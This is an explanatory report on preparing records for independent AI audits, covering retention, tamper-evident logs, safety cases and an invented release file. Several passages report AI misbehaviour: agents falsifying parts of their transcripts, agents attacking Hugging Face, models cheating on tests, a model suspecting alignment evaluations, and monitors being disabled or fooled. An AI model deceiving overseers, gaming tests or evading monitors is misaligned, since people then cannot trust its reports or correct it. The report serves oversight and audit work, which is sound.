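Some people doubt that governments could use such powers well. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," Trump told reporters after the September meeting. The Illinois emergency management agency may struggle to judge a report on deceptive models, but a state can require an audit without conducting it, and the EU can appoint experts. The UK AI Security Institute has built a large technical team, though even its skilled testers made serious mistakes in this summer's testing incidents.

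The shortage of auditors is a more serious objection to requiring audits. If the law requires an audit and no good auditor is available, companies will hire a bad one. California's plan to set standards before anyone has to use them makes sense for this reason, but few people will train as auditors if no company has to hire one. A mandate with a fixed start date a year or two away, as in Illinois, gives auditors a reason to expand and time to do it.

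Money and computing power could still limit what auditors do. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI provided free. The Illinois law entitles an auditor to materials but does not mention computing time. An auditor who had every document but no budget to run the model would have to rely on the company's own tests.

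A weak audit may do more harm than no audit, because customers and courts may trust it. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The center's companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that it is still notoriously hard to build tests that measure what they are supposed to. If a law required a particular safety test today, companies could keep passing it long after it stopped being informative.

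Researchers still disagree about what tests of AI models mean, which is a better argument for requiring access than for requiring a particular test. Regulators can decide fairly easily whether a company handed over its test logs. Illinois could strengthen its law by naming a referee to settle disputes about what is "reasonably necessary" within days, and by requiring the published report to list any material the developer withheld. The EU already requires something similar to this list for platform audits.

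## Preparing data, models and records for a later audit

A right to see records does little for an auditor if the company never made them or has since deleted them. An auditor who comes a year after a model's release should be able to trace any claim about the model to the evidence, rerun the key tests on the same version, and see who decided to release it and what they knew. The company has to prepare for this while it is building the model, because although it can write a missing summary later, it can't recover a checkpoint it has overwritten.

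The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face breach were limited by the way OpenAI had logged its agents in July, and OpenAI's cooperation in August could not fully make up for this. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, still had to reconstruct the times of the agents' messages. They also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. According to METR (2026), OpenAI later supplied a more comprehensive set of transcripts to fix gaps the researchers had noted.

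### Datasheets, model cards and SMACTR

Much of the advice on AI records comes from older industries. US rules, for example, made producers of medical devices keep a design history file, with evidence of how they had designed, reviewed, tested and changed each device. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, drew on this practice for SMACTR, a method for auditing an AI system before launch. The name comes from its five stages:

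1. **Scoping.** The auditors ask what the system is for and whom it could harm. The product team hands over its requirements and the principles it has promised to follow.
2. **Mapping.** The auditors list who worked on which part, interview them, and start a table of how each part could fail and what would happen if it did.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the documents on the data, the model and the design, and check them against a list.
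4. **Testing.** They test the system for the risks they consider most serious.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles and agree with the product team on what to fix.

Two documents from the third stage are still widely used. A datasheet, proposed by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, describes what is in a dataset and how and why someone assembled it. A model card, proposed by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, describes a model's intended uses, performance and known limits. Raji and colleagues give the example of a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The datasheet shows that 77.8% of the training images are of people aged 45 or under, so the auditors know to test the booth on older customers. The model card warns that someone might misuse the system by treating a smile as proof of happiness.

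SMACTR is a method for a company's own staff, although Raji and colleagues hoped that third parties would also use the documents it produces. They noted that AI teams work quickly and in short cycles, which makes their work harder to audit. Documents are sometimes missing, and the auditors may have to write them afterwards. An outsider should be wary of documents written this way, because the writer already knew the outcome.

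ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers a company's management of AI more broadly. It requires documented risk assessments, clear responsibilities and regular internal audits, and its controls cover the origin of data, event logs and relations with suppliers. A certificate is useful evidence that a company has a system for keeping records, but it does not show that a particular model passed a particular test.

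### What to keep and for how long

Legal retention periods are only a rough guide to how long records should be kept. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires technical documentation to be kept for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months. *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), a Future of Life Institute survey of AI companies, includes as one possible answer that the company logs all internal use of its models and keeps the logs for at least 30 days. Logs deleted after 30 days could help investigate a recent incident but would not be available for an audit a year later.

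The periods in this table are suggestions based on how long each record is likely to matter and how much harm a leak could do. A model's life ends when nobody, including the company's own staff, uses it any more.

| Record | What to write down or save | How long | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources, licences and filtering | Source, date, licence or other legal basis, hash of the files, each filter's settings, amount removed | Documentation: model's life plus five years. Data: as long as licences and privacy law allow | To see what the model learned from and whether it had already seen the test questions |
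| Training code, settings and checkpoints | Code version, settings, scoring rules, parent of each checkpoint, reason for each change of course | Checkpoints that anyone used, and those on either side of a major change: life plus five years. Others: one year after release | To rerun tests and find out when a behaviour began |
| Tests | Claim, test version, prompts, scoring rules, checkpoint, tools, budget, all transcripts, failed and abandoned runs | Life plus five years | To check the result and repeat it |
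| Safeguard changes | Old and new settings, products affected, dates, approver, tests before and after | Life plus five years | To know which protections were active on a given day |
| Incidents | Start, discovery, model version, active safeguards, full transcript, cause, repair | Ten years | To spot patterns across several models |
| Release decisions and dissent | Evidence seen, version approved, conditions, people involved, objections and replies | Ten years | To find out who knew what |
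| Deployment logs | Time, version, tools used, safeguards triggered, coded account name, text where necessary | Internal use: two years. Customers' conversations: up to six months, with a small sample kept longer | To compare real use with the tests |

Records of training data should include the filter settings, which are easy to overlook. A filter that removes 2% of web pages and one that removes 40% can have the same one-line description. The company should also measure the overlap between the training data and its test questions while it still has the data. If a licence expires or someone exercises a right to have their data deleted, the company may have to erase files the auditor would have wanted. It can usually keep the hash of the whole collection, the counts and the overlap figure.

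Training records are most useful if they cover the middle of training as well as the end. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) concerns post-training, the stages where a developer shapes the behaviour of a model that has already learned to predict text. Apollo thinks signs of scheming might appear partway through and no longer be visible by the final checkpoint. An outside auditor looking for these signs would need intermediate checkpoints, the example answers used in training, the tasks and scoring rules, and the model's attempts at those tasks.

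Apollo Research also asks developers to log how they respond to bad behavior during training. Suppose a model starts to cheat on programming tasks because the scoring program has a flaw. The developer can fix the program and restart from a checkpoint that predates the cheating, or continue training and add examples of honest work. Both final models may look honest, but the second may only have learned to hide its cheating. Apollo worries that developers could make many such corrections, each reasonable on its own, and end up training the model to look good. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of this is acceptable, so the log can't settle whether a model is safe. But it does record which repair the developer chose, which an auditor can't work out from the final weights.

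Good training records can also reduce how much a company has to share. Apollo suggests that a first pilot could use two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave very differently. The evaluator would see only the training data used between them, which is possible only if the company saved both checkpoints.

A test score means little without a description of the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends reporting the claim, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, how the evaluators drew out the model's abilities, and how they checked that the result was valid. The system includes the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. OpenAI cites a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.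 An auditor who unknowingly repeated the test with the smaller budget could underestimate how dangerous the model is.

The transcripts let a later reader correct the score. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some successes came from cheating, a correction they could not have made from a table of results. The model's written reasoning also belongs in the file. When Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, the model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment.

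To repeat a test, an auditor also needs the files and programs the model worked with. If another model graded the answers, the company should save that model too, because a newer grader may be stricter. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have no standardised way to analyse logs. This is a good reason to save raw transcripts as well as the company's analysis of them, since later methods may reveal problems that the company missed.

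Safeguards need their own log because a company may change them many times between model releases. If a customer received a dangerous answer, the auditor has to know whether someone had loosened a filter the day before. The log should also include monitor tests and failures. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers, working inside Anthropic and playing the part of an AI model, disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also covered the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost at once, so a current model would find this very hard to do. Still, a month without alarms is weak evidence of good behaviour unless the company can show that the monitor was running and that someone had recently tested it.

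For incidents, the aim is to let an investigator work out the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of cause: problems in the system, such as dangerous training data; problems in the context, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page; and errors in the model's reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. An investigator can tell these apart with activity logs, documentation of the system, and details of the tools the agent used.

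METR also wants investigators to be able to interview staff, search the training data and run every model involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A company should therefore save the exact model version as soon as it discovers an incident, even if it never meant to release it. It should record both when the incident began and when someone noticed, because the delay is itself a finding. At OpenAI, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and the discovery that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

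A page or two is enough to document a release decision. Minutes often record the outcome and leave out the argument, so anyone who disagreed should be able to add a short statement that managers can answer but not edit. Some people will object only if their name stays out of the file, and a job title or code can usually replace it.

Deployment logs are the hardest records for a company to decide how to keep, because the text an auditor would most like to read is also the most private. The company should log internal use more fully than customer use, since staff often run models with wide permissions. For customer use, it can keep daily counts of requests and triggered safeguards, the full text of serious incidents, and a random sample of ordinary conversations. It should draw the sample before anyone reads the conversations, so that nobody can leave out embarrassing ones.

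### Linking the records to claims

An archive of this size needs an index, and a safety case can serve as one because it links specific claims to evidence. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could build a safety case to show that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming.

A simpler claim might be that a model cannot do serious damage inside the company without someone noticing. This could depend on three other claims: the monitor catches nearly all attempts at sabotage in tests, it covers every tool the model can use, and staff respond to alarms within an hour. The evidence would be a set of test transcripts, a dated list of tools and connections, and the alarm log. An auditor can check any of the three claims directly against its record. If an engineer connects a new tool, the second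 claim and the main claim both fail until someone extends the monitor to cover it.

Thin evidence can be hard to notice in a neat argument, and a company will choose claims it can support. The file should therefore have a section under each claim for evidence against it, such as a failed run or an employee's objection. An auditor who found that section empty would at least know to ask whether anybody had looked for such evidence.

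Outside evaluations need some extra context, which Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose to record in a standard form. An audit card covers six subjects:

- who the auditors are, with their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and when the findings will be out of date
- how they did it
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- how the company chose and paid them
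- who reviewed the work, and how readers can report errors

Throughout, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average was 0.86. The lowest averages were 0.15, for how auditors were selected and paid, and 0.35, for access and resources. No report included the conditions that would make its findings obsolete. The scores are coarse and measure only what the reports disclosed, so a report with a low score may describe excellent work. Some evaluators have since become more open. METR, for example, has described OpenAI's power to block METR's conclusions.

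The missing expiry conditions are easy to add. Staufer and colleagues suggest conditions such as substantial further training, a change in the system's components, or a new use. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. The company could attach each claim to a model version and a safeguard version, and have its software mark the claim as unverified when either changes.

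### Making the records hard to alter

An auditor who arrives a year later needs some assurance that nobody has altered the records to make them look better. The first step is version control, which programmers already use for code. It stores every change to a document along with its author and date, so the auditor can see, for example, that a manager rewrote a risk assessment just before launch. However, an administrator can often alter this change history as well.

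An append-only log is harder to change because people can add entries but not edit or delete them. One way to build it is to give each entry a hash that also depends on the entry before:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ).

If someone alters entry 500 in a hash-chained log, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. They could still recalculate the whole chain and present it as the original. To make this detectable, the company can send the latest hash to an outside body every day, with a timestamp. This commits the company to the log's contents without revealing them. If someone later changed an entry from March, the recalculated chain would no longer match the hashes the outside body had received since that entry was made.

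A log that nobody can edit may conflict with the right to have personal data deleted. The company can avoid most of this conflict by storing the personal text separately and putting only a commitment to it in the log. If the company later deletes the text and the random number used in the commitment, the chain stays intact and what remains reveals practically nothing about the person.

Companies also have to protect logs from the models they describe. If an agent can change the program that writes its transcript, the transcript may be false from the start, and a hash can only detect later changes. A separate program that the agent cannot reach should record and timestamp each action and sign the entry. In October 2026, METR argued that companies should treat tools for observing AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because the systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.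 It also reported that month that two researchers had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

The auditor can test the archive by sampling. Suppose someone has altered 1% of a large set of records, and the auditor compares 300 of them, chosen at random, with independent copies. Each check has a 99% chance of landing on an unaltered record, so the chance of finding at least one altered record is

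1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If all 300 are unchanged, the auditor can be fairly confident that less than about 1% of the records have changed. The size of the archive hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

This result assumes that the auditor recognises every altered record they check. If they notice only half, the chance falls to 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. Sampling is also much better at finding widespread tampering than a single important change. If someone has altered 0.1% of the records, 300 checks have only a 26% chance of finding an altered one, and the auditor would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%. If the only false entry in a million is the date on which staff received the model, a random sample will almost certainly miss it. The auditor should check such entries directly against other systems, such as login records.

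The auditor must also choose the sample, and choose it from a complete list of records. A company that chooses the sample itself can make sure the records in it are clean, and records missing from the list cannot be selected.

### Making the records easy to share

Trustworthy records can still be useless to an outsider if every request takes a lawyer two weeks. Companies can avoid much of this delay by deciding who may see a record when they create it. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that someone could pass on in a few sentences, such as an algorithm. Limits on how much data leaves the company protect bulk material, while short secrets need limits on who reads them. Four labels would cover most files:

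- **Public:** model cards, the list of safety claims, the names of tests
- **Confidential:** dates, scores, incident summaries and decisions, for any auditor who has signed an agreement
- **On site:** transcripts, data and weights, which the auditor can use on the company's systems
- **Named readers:** training methods and hazardous details, for particular members of the audit team

Personal data should be in separate files from the start, with codes linking them to the other records. If a test log contains an engineer's name on every line, someone will have to remove the names later, probably under time pressure.

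Brundage and colleagues suggest a summarised or redacted report for outsiders and a full one for the board, executives and sometimes regulators. A company can prepare its own documents similarly by putting secret details in numbered annexes. For example, the main text of an incident report would describe what the model did and how serious it was, and an annex would explain the training method involved. The company could then withhold the annex without redacting the main text.

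A company should negotiate audit terms before signing a supplier contract, because it has far less bargaining power afterward. A contract for data or a model should let the buyer show the contract's terms and the supplier's documents to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. It should also require the supplier to keep relevant records for an agreed period, report incidents, announce changes to the model in advance, and name someone to answer an auditor's questions. If the supplier will not agree, the buyer should keep a record of the refusal so that the auditor knows why the material is missing.

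A standing questionnaire saves work because a company can update its earlier answers instead of starting again, and comparing the two sets of answers shows what has changed. For the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR asked the four participating companies how they used AI agents internally, which incidents they had seen and how they monitored their models. Information about the models' architecture also showed that they could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. According to METR, when OpenAI later asked it to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, the company provided updated answers to the questionnaire's key claims. METR ran a second assessment exercise from August to October 2026.

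Each answer in the questionnaire should have an owner, a date and a link to the evidence. Some answers in the pilot were only assertions, for example that the companies had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Without training records to support such an assertion, an auditor can rely on it only as far as they trust the company. The questionnaire should make clear which answers the auditor can check.

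OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex harness. Such guides matter because a badly configured harness can make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI asks outside evaluators of capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, the tool that ordinary users are likely to have. This is a reasonable minimum, but evaluators should be free to use other methods, since the developer's preferred setup may not bring out the worst behaviour. The file should also state how much computing power each test needs, so that the company can set aside enough for an auditor to repeat it.

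The best way to test these preparations is to rehearse an audit. The company gives three published claims to an employee who had no part in building the model. The employee has two days to find the evidence, rerun one test and name whoever made the decision. They use a new account with the same permissions an auditor would have, and send all their questions to the company's audit contact. Most of the problems they find will probably be routine, such as a broken link, an expired password or a test that runs only on a former employee's laptop, and will be much easier to fix before a real audit begins.

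### An audit file for an invented release

Larkmoor, an invented company with 3,000 employees, is about to release a large model called Tern 4. Pellworth, an invented firm with 12 employees, uses a supplier's model to sort tenants' repair requests by urgency. Both can organise their audit files the same way, although Pellworth's could fit in one shared folder.

| Part of the file | Larkmoor, which built the model | Pellworth, which buys it in |
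|---|---|---|
| Claims | All public safety claims, each with its evidence and expiry conditions | A few claims, such as "a person sees every urgent request within an hour" |
| System | Hash and family tree of every checkpoint that staff or customers used | Supplier's model name and version, dates of changes, Pellworth's own instructions to the model |
| Data | Source list, licences, filter log, datasheets | Supplier's public documentation; a description of the tenant data it sends |
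| Tests | Numbered list of all runs, with transcripts, harness and costs | 200 old requests with the correct answers, rerun after every change |
| Safeguards and incidents | History of filters and monitors; incident reports with saved model versions | List of wrongly sorted requests and what staff did about them |
| Decision | Release minutes, objections and replies | One page signed by the owner, with any employee's concerns |
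| Logs | Full internal logs; counts and samples of customer use | Six months of requests, with codes in place of names |
| Access for auditors | Contact team, secure workspace, accounts, reserved computing power | One named person, a test account, the supplier's contact |

On 2 June, Larkmoor plans to announce that it tested Tern 4 for attempts to evade monitoring before any employee used it, and found none. A member of the audit team checks the claim and finds these entries:

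- **5 May, run 869:** Engineers abandoned the test after 31 attempts because a server failed. A reviewer marked two transcripts as unclear.
- **6 May, run 871:** Checkpoint 212 made no attempt to evade monitoring in 400 trials.
- **9 May:** The training team produced checkpoint 230 from checkpoint 212, with extra training in programming.
- **11 May:** Forty engineers received checkpoint 230.
- **12 May:** A safety researcher objected that nobody had tested checkpoint 230. The project lead replied that the extra training was minor but agreed to a new test.
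- **20 May, run 902:** Checkpoint 230 made no attempt to evade monitoring in 400 trials.

The announcement would be wrong, because employees used checkpoint 230 for nine days before Larkmoor tested it. Larkmoor can still correct it to say that it tested an earlier version first and tested the employees' version nine days after they received it. It should also have someone reread the two unclear transcripts. A year later, an auditor could follow the same entries within an hour and rerun the test on both checkpoints. An auditor who had only run 902 and the final announcement might never learn that there were two versions.

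Real companies make similar claims. When the Future of Life Institute's survey asked companies whether outside safety tests came before broad internal use, their answers included "before", "after" and "partial". An auditor would need entries like Larkmoor's to check any of these answers.

Pellworth cannot save the model, and the supplier may withdraw it, so a later auditor may be unable to rerun it. This makes Pellworth's saved outputs more important than Larkmoor's. Pellworth should use a fixed version of the model if the supplier offers one, and rerun its 200 requests before switching to a new version. If 60 of those requests are urgent and the model sorts them all correctly, the true rate of missed emergencies could still be almost 5%, by the same reasoning as in the sampling example. Pellworth should record this limit beside the result and have a person check the requests the model marks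 as non-urgent every day.

### Cost, missing records and legal caution

Most of these records are cheap to store. A million test transcripts of 50,000 tokens each take up about 200 gigabytes, at roughly four bytes per token, and would cost $4 a month to store at a monthly price of two cents per gigabyte. At the same price, 100 checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model, at 2 terabytes each, would cost about $4,000 a month, which is little for a company that can afford to train such a model. An auditor needs only the weights to test a checkpoint, but the company would have to save several times as much data to resume training from it.

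Staff time is a bigger expense, because someone has to write down reasons, label files and answer questions. Companies can reduce it by having software record versions, dates and settings, so that staff only have to explain their decisions. An archive also creates a security risk, because it puts the company's most valuable material in one place. The company should store the index separately and protect old weights and training methods as strongly as current ones.

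Perfectly preserved records can still mislead if the company chose which ones to make. Suppose a model passes a safety test in 40% of runs. If the team runs the test five times and files only a successful run, the chance that it will have one to file is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%.

A company could leave test runs out of its records, and the transcripts it did file would still be genuine, with matching hashes. To make omissions visible, the company's software can number every run before it starts, so that a missing run leaves a gap. The auditor can also compare the list of runs with the bills for computing power. Informal tests are harder to catch, because an engineer can try a few prompts in a chat window and mention the result in conversation. The company could at least require a run number for any result that someone cites in a release decision.

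Legal advice can also lead companies to keep fewer records. A lawyer who has seen a careless message become evidence against a client may tell staff to discuss problems by phone or to delete drafts quickly. This may help in some lawsuits, but it leaves the company unable to prove that it was careful, and the next team may repeat a mistake that nobody wrote down. In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit also has to preserve relevant records, and a court can punish it for deleting them.

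A sensible compromise is to write less commentary but keep all the evidence. Staff can record what they observed, what they decided and why, and discuss legal liability separately with the company's lawyers. The company should set deletion dates in advance and apply them to good and bad results alike, except where a lawsuit or audit is under way. At Larkmoor, the file would then contain the researcher's objection of 12 May as two sentences and a reply, which is far easier to defend than 40 angry chat messages or an unexplained gap in the records.
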